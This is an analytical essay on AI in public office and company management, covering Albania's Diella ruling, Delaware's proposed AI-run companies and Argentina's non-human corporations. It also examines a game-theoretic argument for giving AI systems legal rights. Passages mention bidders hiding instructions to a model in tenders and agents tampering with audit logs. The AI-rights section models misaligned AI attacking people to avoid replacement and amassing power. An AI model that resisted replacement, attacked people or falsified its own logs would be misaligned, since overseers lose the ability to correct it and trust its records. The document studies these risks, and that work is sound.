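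The court also set conditions for using AI in the exercise of public power (Radio Nacional, 2026). The state needs a clear and predictable legal framework, especially where the results may affect citizens' rights or obligations. Institutions must provide human oversight, protect personal data, prevent discrimination, secure the system against attack, and be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated its data. Responsibility stays with the official or body that holds the legal power, and officials may not use technology as an excuse.

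The judges had to find that Diella is not an official to dismiss the complaint about eligibility. They did not have to set conditions for government use of AI to decide the case, so a later court might treat those conditions as non-binding guidance. A company that lost a tender after an AI system scored its bid could still cite them, and would probably start by asking which law allowed the ministry to use the system.

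One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far. In a separate opinion, the judge wrote that the court could have rejected the request simply because the passages were not general rules. The judge added that the deputies had never asked the court to settle a dispute over powers or to examine anyone's eligibility, and argued that a court may choose which legal rule applies to a request but may not change what the request is about. The judge feared that if a later applicant brought a proper case on those points, the court might treat them as already settled.

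Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the substance and struck down the passages as unconstitutional. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that an AI system cannot perform that function. They also argued that calling Diella a minister conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet and the state administration are organised, so it was not merely a political choice or a matter of image.

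The majority and the dissenters therefore agreed that a machine cannot be a minister, but disagreed about whether the decrees had tried to make it one. The majority's reading of the decrees is better, because the text gives every duty to Rama. But the dissenters are right that titles matter. The government's website calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. A citizen who believes this may not realise that the responsible minister is the prime minister.

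### Programs that ran for election

Election officials have had an easier task than the Albanian court because a human has had to file the papers for every AI candidacy so far. In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with a robot on his posters and a promise to let AI shape the city's policies. Matsuda was the legal candidate, and he came third of three with about 4,000 votes.

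Steve Endacott, a businessman, ran in Brighton Pavilion at the British general election of July 2024 as "AI Steve", a chatbot that talked to voters and gathered their ideas. A panel of volunteers would score the resulting policies, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament according to the outcome. Endacott, who received 179 votes, was legally the candidate and would have taken the seat himself.

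That summer, Victor Miller filed to run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on behalf of VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology. He said that VIC would make all the decisions and he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified elector could run, and that a chatbot was not one. Local officials kept Miller on the ballot under his own name. OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, so Miller moved it to another service. He lost the August primary with about 3% of the vote.

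Political parties have also given AI nominal posts, which the law on public office usually doesn't cover. In Denmark, artists founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 with a chatbot as its leader, but the party did not collect enough signatures to stand for parliament. A small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, announced in September 2025 that an AI would lead it, with a doctoral student assisting the AI.

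Officials in Cheyenne could enforce the rule that a candidate must be human, but they had no rule against a human candidate who promised to obey a program. Perhaps they should not have one, since candidates often promise to follow a party, a manifesto or a local referendum. Voters who knew what Miller was offering could judge it for themselves, and nearly all of them voted for other candidates.

### A minister that cannot be bribed

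The best argument for machine officials is that they have no use for a bribe. A procurement official on a modest salary may control contracts worth millions, so a firm can offer the official several years' pay and still make a profit. A program has no bank account, no relatives in the construction business and no job to hope for after leaving government. It can apply the same test to every bid and record each step for an auditor. Wanting machine officials is reasonable in a country where prosecutors have charged the deputy prime minister over public tenders.

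But a firm can bribe the people who set the program up. Suppose a program awards up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality, and gives the cheapest bid all the price points. Firm A offers to resurface the road for €9 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Firm B asks for €9.6 million and scores 82. A gets 60 + 28 = 88 points, while B gets 56.25 + 32.8 = 89.05 and wins. If someone moves ten points from quality to price, A wins by 91 to about 90.2. Anyone who can adjust the weights after seeing the bids can choose the winner, even though the program applies the same rigged formula to every bid.

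Publishing the weight given to each criterion before firms submit their bids, as European procurement rules generally require, prevents this trick but does not protect the quality marks. If a language model reads the bids and assigns the marks, small changes in wording may change the marks, and a bidder might hide instructions to the model in its documents. A mistake in a national system also affects every ministry that uses it, rather than only the tenders that one human official handles.

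Diella's record so far gives little support to either side. According to the government's web page, it had handled 972,000 interactions up to September 2025, and 36,000 documents carry its digital seal. Those figures come from its earlier work as an assistant on e-Albania, and the page has none for tenders. To show that Diella had reduced corruption, the government would need to compare tenders with and without it. Useful measures would include how many tenders had only one bidder, how far prices fell below official estimates, and how many losing firms appealed successfully.

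Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock* reports corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. In December 2025, a court placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegation is unproven, and nothing in the case shows that Diella itself favoured anyone. But it points to a weakness in the argument about bribery, because the people who build a system are in a good position to rig it.

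The other dispute about Diella shows that responsibility falls on the humans behind an AI minister when something goes wrong. In February 2026, the actor Anila Bisha sued over the use of her face and voice for the avatar. The defendants include the Council of Ministers, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). Bisha could not have sued Diella because it has neither legal personality nor money.

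Governments can still use software in procurement. A program that compares thousands of bids could flag firms that take turns winning or submit suspiciously similar prices, and a human investigator could follow up. This would provide much of the benefit that Rama promised without giving the program any authority.

### The official who signs everything

A bar on AI office-holders would not have stopped Miller from governing Cheyenne on VIC's instructions, and it would not stop a minister from signing every award a program selects. The Albanian court's principle that responsibility stays with the official helps somewhat, since a minister who can go to prison for a rigged tender has a reason to read the file. The principle works poorly when one person is responsible for too much. Rama answers for the entire government as well as Diella, and voters who dislike how a road contract was awarded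 are unlikely to vote out the prime minister over it.

European data protection law already contains a rule against purely formal human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under regulators' guidance, a human reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Union's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee formally approve the decision. But the regulation protects individuals, so a construction firm that lost a road tender could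 not use it.

A statute on public decisions could apply the same idea more widely by providing that an award takes effect only if a named official has examined the bids, had the time and authority to choose differently, and has written down why the winner deserved to win. A court could check some of this from ordinary records. An official who approved 120 awards in an eight-hour day had four minutes for each, not enough to read a bid. The statute should also require a public record of who can change the system's settings and when they change them, because even a careful official may not notice that somebody has altered the scores.

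Auditors would need a way to test whether officials were using their own judgement. They could insert, say, 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into a year's work and withdraw them before they took effect. The number an official caught would show whether they were reading the files or signing whatever arrived. This would be a better test than counting how often officials overrule the program, because a good program should rarely need overruling, and an official could meet a target by rejecting sound recommendations at random.

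Such a rule would slow public services, so it should cover only decisions that involve discretion. Copying a birth date from a register onto a certificate needs no human judgement, and requiring it for each of the 36,000 documents with Diella's seal would bring back the queues that e-Albania was meant to remove. Choosing a contractor, refusing a licence and removing a child from its parents are different, because the official has to weigh facts that can't be looked up in a register.

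The rule would also fit ministers and administrators better than elected legislators. A court can cancel a contract because an official gave no real reasons for it, but members of parliament don't have to explain their votes to a court. If Endacott had won his seat and voted as his chatbot's users wished, only the voters of Brighton Pavilion could have stopped him, at the next election.

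## The case for allowing companies run by AI

Supporters of AI-run companies want the law to openly allow companies that have an AI agent in charge and no human director or manager. Requiring a human director may only hide the fact that a program makes the decisions, if the director can sign whatever it recommends. Supporters argue that AI agents will do business regardless of what legislators do, and that a customer is safer with a registered company that has money, keeps records and discloses that an AI runs it than with an anonymous program.

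### Agents that would trade anyway

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. John Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, which encodes laws and regulations in AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. They expect any ban on agents doing business to fail. They argue that if the United States offers these businesses no legal form that holds them accountable, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. If an agent operates through a company, victims have a defendant to sue, and officials have something to inspect, suspend or close.

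The florist whose records a bookkeeping agent deleted had to find the programmer, and only the agent could spend the money in its wallet. If the agent had managed a registered company, the florist would have had an address for court papers, the owner's name, a bank balance that a court could seize and a log of what the agent did. This would have helped, but legislators could require all of it from the programmer without limiting the programmer's liability. Ohio's House Bill 469, by contrast, would void an AI system's appointment as a company manager.

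Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee behind the plan, told a June 2026 meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. According to Spotlight Delaware, he added that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. His example is evidence that agents already trade, but it is weaker evidence of an accountability gap, because a trade through a large bank has an account holder whom the other side can sue.

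### Businesses that no human could run

Supporters also expect new kinds of business. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that relying on human intermediaries for a legal identity and a bank account now holds agents back. An agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from another company's model, and do so millions of times a day. No human could negotiate that many contracts, and a payment processor's fee of 30 cents per transaction would be 300 times the price of each answer.

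Xu would give agents their own identities and wallets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. When one agent hires another to run a computation, it would deposit the fee with a program that releases it once the second agent proves it has done the work. An agent with no assets could pledge its reputation instead, and would lose future work if it defaulted. Agents would sustain themselves by buying computing power and electricity with their earnings.

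Anybody who can generate a cryptographic key could join this economy without a government's permission, which makes it close to the anonymous trade that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to prevent. Xu accepts that nobody can imprison an agent or fine it in any meaningful way, and relies on the payment programs to enforce agreements. That may work when a computer can check whether the job is done, but it doesn't protect bystanders, who have no agreement to enforce.

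The argument about tiny payments shows that humans can't approve every deal, but a company could still have a human manager. A manager can already give an agent a monthly budget and let it make a million purchases, because American law on electronic contracts lets programs bind the people who use them. With a new legal form, it would be more certain that an agent's decisions count as the company's own, and no human would have to serve as manager and answer for what the agent does in that role.

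### Delaware's draft

Delaware has gone furthest towards creating such a form. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), after the legislature passed House Joint Resolution 7, the commission set up a subcommittee under Callahan to design a regulatory sandbox for agents in company management, and Patibanda-Sanchez formed a working group on its structure. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is the resulting draft, dated 2 June 2026 and mainly written by John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington.

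Sources disagree about whether Delaware announced the plan in June or July because it became public in two steps. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported on 30 June that the committee had proposed the legislation that month, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez presented it to a national audience in Fortune on 14 July. The law firm Fasken wrote in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) on 30 November that the proposal was still pending, with the legislature due to return in January 2027. The proposal would impose a tax, so it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

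An Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, would have exactly one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The general rules would let a person or a Delaware company be the member. But only companies and other organisations could apply during the trial, so an individual who wanted an AIC would first have to form an ordinary company to own it. An AIC could not directly own another AIC, though it might get round this by owning an ordinary company that owned the second one.

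The agent would run the business without routine supervision, but the member would choose the agent and could change its training, take out profits and close the company at any time. An AIC that lost its member would have to dissolve, so the agent could not end up owning itself. This removes much of the worry about AI agents building up wealth that no human can inherit. Under the draft, only the member may start a case to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction.

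*Capital.* The member would have to put in cash at the start and keep the AIC "adequately capitalized", meaning that it can stay in business, has enough capital for its line of work and can pay its debts on time. The AIC would also have to hold a minimum amount of cash, and its assets would have to exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $50,000, an AIC with debts of $30,000 would need more than $80,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash. Cash means currency or an unrestricted bank balance, so a wallet of digital tokens probably would not count.

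*Records and limits.* The agent would have to document each of its actions in a signed record, and the member could read everything. Fasken also describes a safeguard in which each agent would check every planned activity against encoded limits before acting. The draft of 2 June does not require this, but it does confine the company to a written statement of purpose and require a summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training. The committee that admits companies could still make encoded limits a condition of entry.

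*Knowledge and intent.* Fraud and many other claims depend on what the defendant knew or meant to do, which is hard to prove about software. Under the draft, courts would presume that the agent knows any information it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would foresee. This is a sensible answer to a problem that existing law handles badly, but its limits are unclear because a model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous amount.

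*Disclosure.* Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose:

- its member's name and its registration number;
- the liability protection that it and its member have;
- that the state does not endorse it;
- when the test will end;
- where to complain, and that the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, would hear any dispute.

An AIC's name would also have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals. Read literally, it would let an AIC test its service only on companies and other organisations, so a florist who had not formed a company could not be a customer. This would protect ordinary consumers from bad bargains, but would not help a pedestrian knocked down by an AIC's delivery robot.

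*Entry and removal.* A committee would decide whom to admit. Its ten voting members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, or their designees. Applicants could ask for exemptions from state laws and licences, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse to waive it. Criminal and consumer protection law would always apply. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down. The secretary of state could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved.

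The draft rules out only banking, so much depends on how cautious the committee is. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he did not think a company would do that in practice.

Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after opening, and the Act would lapse 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. If the state took the full six months allowed to prepare, the sandbox and the Act would end together. The committee's final report would be due six months later, so legislators might have to decide on renewal without it. Interim reports are optional. The records that companies give to officials would be exempt from public disclosure, and nobody could appeal against the committee's decision to admit a company, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise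 a trial "in daylight".

### Who pays for a million-dollar loss

The member would normally lose only what it had put in. A victim who wanted more would have to show one of the following:

- the AIC was not adequately capitalised at the time of the harmful act, which would reopen the argument that it was merely the member's instrument or agent;
- the member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines broadly enough to include violations that the member should have recognised;
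- the member let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose.

The member would also remain liable for its own conduct, such as installing an agent that it knew to be faulty.

Suppose an AIC with $100,000 in the bank and no debts controls the cooling in food warehouses. The agent misreads a sensor and turns off the refrigeration at ten firms, and each loses $100,000 of stock, for a total loss of $1 million. The table leaves out legal costs, which would reduce every recovery.

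| Rule | Paid by the AIC | Paid by somebody else | Victims recover | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limited liability | $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, $500,000 of cover | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, $1 million of cover | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Member liable, with $5 million | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1 million | Nothing |
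| Member liable, but itself a company with $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 |

Under ordinary limited liability each firm gets back $10,000, or ten cents on the dollar. Each would get the same if a human had managed the company, and most American states require no minimum capital of an ordinary limited liability company. Supporters can fairly say that an AIC would leave victims no worse off than many small businesses do now. The last row shows why making the member liable may achieve little in Delaware's sandbox, where every member would itself be a company or another organisation, and the people behind it could have a second layer of limited liability. Applicants would also have to prove that they are adequately capitalised, but the draft's definition of that phrase was written for AICs, and only the AIC would have a duty to maintain capital later.

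It is unclear which row describes the draft. One clause requires the member to add whatever capital the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalised, and another lets creditors enforce that duty. After the accident, the AIC owes $1 million. With a minimum of $50,000, it would need more than $1.05 million in assets, so the member would have to contribute more than $950,000 and the victims could recover everything. But a third clause frees the member from liability for the company's debts, whether "by way of contribution or otherwise", if it would be liable only because it is the member.

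A court could reconcile these clauses by deciding that the duty to add capital covers foreseeable business needs but not a sudden disaster. That reading fits the aim of limited liability but leaves the victims with $100,000. They might reply that $100,000 was never enough capital for a company that controlled $1 million of other people's food. The legislature should settle the question before it votes, since it could decide who bears a $900,000 loss.

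Compulsory insurance would avoid most of this uncertainty, and it would also test whether the business earns more than the damage it is expected to cause. If the chance of the accident is 2% a year, an insurer would need at least $20,000 a year to provide $1 million of cover. Suppose the AIC makes a profit of $15,000 a year before insurance. Without insurance, the member risks an average of only $2,000 a year (2% of $100,000) and will want to continue, even though the expected damage exceeds the profit. With insurance, the member would have to make the agent safer, raise prices or close the company.

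The draft permits insurance but does not require it. A requirement could keep out useful businesses at first, because insurers have little experience with AI managers and might charge far too much or refuse cover. But a sandbox is a good place to collect the data insurers lack, and the committee could begin with businesses where an accident would cost little.

### Argentina's non-human companies

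In a Financial Times column in June 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a much less restricted model, a "non-human corporation" that, as Mint summarised it, AI would own as well as operate. It would pay low taxes, choose its own governance rules and face no regulation. El Destape's *Milei impulsa un plan de empresas “sin humanos”* reports that Milei called limited liability a precondition for such companies. A24's *Javier Milei defendió el desarrollo de una IA sin regulación estatal* reports that he wants Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail.

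Delaware would require an owner, dissolve any AIC that lost one, and admit companies one at a time to a temporary trial. Milei's plan would make human shareholders optional and require no trial, and the government would promise not to regulate AI. If the company in the warehouse example had no shareholders, the victims would still get $100,000, but they would have no member to sue for the rest. Nobody would have an interest in closing the company if it became dangerous, and nobody would receive its profits if it prospered.

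Milei's government sent a new General Companies Law to Congress on 29 May 2026 (file PE-193/26, according to Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*). According to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, the bill would create an "automated company", which needs no employees for its ordinary operation, and recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which run according to a protocol that AI agents might write. The bill is easy to confuse with Milei's investment bill, the Súper RIGI, which has no provision for non-human companies, as El Destape points out.

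The bill, as described, goes less far than the column, because a company without employees can still have human shareholders and need not be owned by AI. Article 14 makes these companies liable for damage with their own assets, but Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros* objects that it does not specify who controls those assets or who would face criminal charges. Pessarini reports that courts could reach the personal wealth of the people behind a company if the harm was intentional. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told her that intent would be very hard to prove because algorithms have no will. Delaware's presumptions about knowledge and intent would answer part of his objection, at least in civil cases.

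The government took the idea from an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic, but its bill specifies none of the paper's safeguards. According to Pessarini, these were supervisory bodies, insurance, a switch to turn the system off, and a human committee that would share liability for the company's debts. With such a committee, an Argentine company could have protected its victims better than an AIC, since the committee members would have had to pay what the company could not.

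Senators resumed committee debate on the bill on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, after criticism, the government decided to amend the bill, mainly the part on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). It was still in committee in late September. A rival bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), would also provide for automated companies, but its title includes "human responsibility".

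The historian Yuval Noah Harari has been the best-known critic of Milei's plan. Letra P reports his warning that such companies could create enormous wealth while giving AI a universal key to financial, economic and political systems. Better compensation for victims would not address his concern about power, because an insured company with no human owner could still buy land, lobby and outlive its founders.

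### Critics of the Delaware plan

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the Delaware idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about people outsourcing their liability, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’: Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative*. His doubt about demand is reasonable, since Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. The investor Mark Cuban had, however, urged states in April to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!"

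Patibanda-Sanchez rejects the charge about liability, saying that Delaware was "not trying to shield liability" but to define where it lands when something goes wrong. Zeberkiewicz, however, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would enter the sandbox to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Both descriptions fit the draft, which names the AIC as the defendant and protects the member behind it. But a rule can define where liability lands without protecting the owner. California's AB 316 partly does this by stopping defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the most likely outcome was an "overly generous" shield without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

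Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware had no overarching plan for handling harm that AI-run companies might do, and that nobody knew which businesses the committee would admit. The draft does include a plan for closing companies, which requires applicants to explain how they would stop the agent and who would take over its obligations to customers. Its only provision for victims whose losses exceed the company's money is the disputed duty to add capital. The obvious additions, which Fasken lists, are insurance, a guarantee from the parent company and higher capital for riskier businesses.

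Critics cited by Fasken add that a human manager faces penalties that would not deter an AI agent, and also has a reputation to protect and perhaps a conscience. The draft tries to put some of this pressure on the member, who would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care. But only the member may sue in the company's name, so it is unclear who would enforce those duties while the company is still running.

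Patibanda-Sanchez's main reply to such doubts is that a trial is meant to resolve them. She wants to make the AIC permanent law only if the tests go well, instead of "just trying it out for the first time". This is a good argument for a small trial with low-risk companies, but it would be more convincing if the draft said what result would count as failure.

Norm Ai also has a financial interest in this debate. Norm Ai (2026) says it leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for companies to take part. It sells software for following rules, so it would gain customers if AI managers had to prove that they follow rules, and still more if Delaware made encoded guardrails compulsory. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements the two had. These facts are a reason to want independent evidence for Nay's arguments,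 though they don't refute them.

The state also has a financial interest. It collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies registered there, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit". A trial would raise little directly, since each AIC would pay $1,000 a year and 20,000 of them would add only about 1% to what the state collects from companies. The state would gain more from a permanent form that businesses elsewhere chose to use.

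Politicians have become more cautious since the summer. Senator Stephanie Hansen supported the original resolution, and Delaware News quoted her as saying it would put the state ahead of others. By September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, she told WHYY that "we don't have a handle on this". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the committee, demanded documents from Meyer in October and wrote that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

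Callahan answers that the incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while Delaware's sandbox is a supervised legal trial. He likens the first to a firewall and the second to a fire code, and says nobody scraps the fire code because a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is correct, but Delaware's supervisors would rely on the agent's own signed records of what it had done. Fasken notes that agents in recent incidents manipulated records and audit logs. Officials could reduce this risk by comparing the agent's log with records it cannot edit, such as the bank's list of payments and the hosting firm's list of running programs.

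## The case for giving AI systems legal rights

An AI agent running one of Delaware's proposed companies would have no rights of its own. Some scholars want the law to go further by letting AI systems own property and sue in their own names. Their main argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether machines can feel anything. A separate moral argument starts from the possibility that some machines have feelings.

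### Why an AI system might attack first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the safety argument using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It considers AI systems that are about as capable as people, can anticipate what people will do, and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Under current law, an AI system with its own goals is property. If it shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would help the owner if the system resisted. A system that expects this has a reason to disable people before they can act, and people who realise this have a reason to shut it down sooner. The threat of punishment would not deter the system any further, because it already expects to lose everything.

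The simplest version of the game has two players, people and AI. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

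Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

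Salib and Goldstein model a rule that protects AI systems from deletion or the worst mistreatment but still lets owners make them work. Under this rule, an obedient AI gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so the outcome in the model is peace.

But this peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 in the original game instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. People also give something up whenever they honour the protection, so the AI has a reason to doubt that they will keep honouring it.

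### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. An AI system could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce payment for the vaccine, but it couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court in place.

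Each trade in the model is worth only 3 to each side. The two sides can trade repeatedly, but either can attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best response to a partner who trades, but attacking is still the best response to an attacker, because 1,000 is better than nothing. The game therefore has two equilibria, and the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they expect both sides to choose trade because it leaves both far better off. They also think enacting the rights would signal that people intend to trade.

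The more trade is worth to an AI, the less sure it needs to be that people will trade too. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, the AI should trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that they will. At 6,000 it needs to be just over 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17% is enough. The rights would therefore do the most good where both sides expected a long and very profitable relationship.

Research on trade between people gives the argument some support. Salib and Goldstein cite findings that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and that Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian stocks in a randomised experiment became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war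 in 1914. All this evidence also comes from trade between humans, who have similar abilities and needs.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* extends the proposal to AI agents that show signs of misalignment. People would give these agents the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the rights of an adult, including ownership of themselves. The post concedes that this looks risky. Freeing them could also teach other agents that they can win freedom by resisting their owners.

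### What the game assumes

The result depends on several assumptions:

- People act as one player, and so do AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies with identical goals might well act together. People are less likely to, because one company could provoke an AI system that then retaliated against everybody.
- The AI's goals stay the same. If a company retrains the system every few months, the system that made a bargain may not be the one that has to keep it.
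- The two sides have comparable power. People can control a weak system without giving it rights, and an overwhelmingly strong one has nothing to fear from a war.
- Both sides expect to keep trading indefinitely, and they care as much about later trades as earlier ones.
- People continue to have something to sell.
- The AI can trust people's promises.

Trade can never be worth more than attack if each trade counts for too much less than the one before. Salib and Goldstein say that players who cared less about the future would generally just need more trades, but at a discount of 0.06% per trade, even an endless series is worth only 5,000 (3 divided by 0.0006), so with any steeper discount trade is never worth more than attack. At one trade a day, that discount comes to about 20% a year, and a system that expected its maker to replace it within two years might discount the future more steeply.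 The problem would disappear if the system could make thousands of equally valuable trades a day.

Human promises are at least as hard to trust, because a legislature that grants property rights can also take them away. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments seldom tax foreign companies so heavily that their property becomes worthless, even though those companies cannot vote, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. Governments do sometimes take foreign companies' property, as Mexico did with foreign oil companies in 1938.

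Salib and Goldstein also weaken the promise by arguing that granting rights too early carries little risk. If some AI systems did something terrible, they argue, people would unite against them and the rights would probably not stand in the way. This may reassure people, but a well-behaved AI system would have reason to worry about losing its rights because of another system's actions.

### An AI that grows rich and then attacks

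Trade would make the AI richer, so it could attack later from a stronger position. The model leaves this out because it gives an attacker the same total payoff however much it has already earned. In an example in the article's appendix, three trades bring each side 12 and a successful attack brings 10, so trading looks better. But if an AI could make two trades, keep the 8 it had earned and then attack, it would get 18.

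Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger separately from the game, arguing that war is destructive even for a strong attacker. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and the fighting would destroy 20% of everything, each can expect 40% from a war, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them both more.

This shows why a war might never happen, but the terms of peace depend on each side's chance of winning one. If trade raised the AI's chance of victory to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and people could expect 8%. The AI would then accept peace only if people kept less than 28%. People could lose most of their wealth through a series of peaceful bargains, which resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

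Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would increase the danger only if an AI system started with moderate power, used its rights to gain more, and became so strong that it neither feared a war nor wanted to trade. They add that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the war.

Neither point is very reassuring. A misaligned system could use money to increase its power, and many systems might start out with moderate power, so the dangerous case could be common. The claim about delay also assumes that the first game is right and that the system would otherwise attack. If people could have contained it, giving it rights would have created the danger. Even a delay could be disastrous, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because people might have survived an early war but would be certain to lose a later one.

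Salib and Goldstein's main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and it could make them disclose how they use computing power. Fines would depend on how far a violation helped a system escape control, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Salib and Goldstein argue that only a system with rights can respond to such penalties, because a system with no property has nothing to lose. They also want people to keep some means of hurting an AI system that attacks them, such as an imperfect off switch or an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips.

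Copying could make both the incentives and the fines ineffective. Salib and Goldstein warn that if AI systems could reproduce without oversight, they might soon greatly outnumber people, and large groups of copies might coordinate so well that they no longer gained from cooperating with people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems rights to reproduction, privacy and self-improvement, but they leave open whether AI systems should vote. Someone who accepts their whole argument would oppose a ban on AI systems owning property but support limits on self-replication.

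The fines would also need a rule about who counts as the owner. If 1,000 copies each had a separate account and one broke the law, a fine limited to that copy's account would barely hurt the group. Treating all the copies as one legal person would solve this, but harmless copies would then be fined for what a distant copy had done.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

The incentive to trade disappears if people have nothing that an AI system wants. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. In their example, Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

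An AI system can copy itself, so it might never run short of time as Alice does, but it could still run short of chips. If it needed every chip for its own project, it might pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not need advanced chips to live. But the argument would fail if the system ran short of energy, because people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that such a system would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

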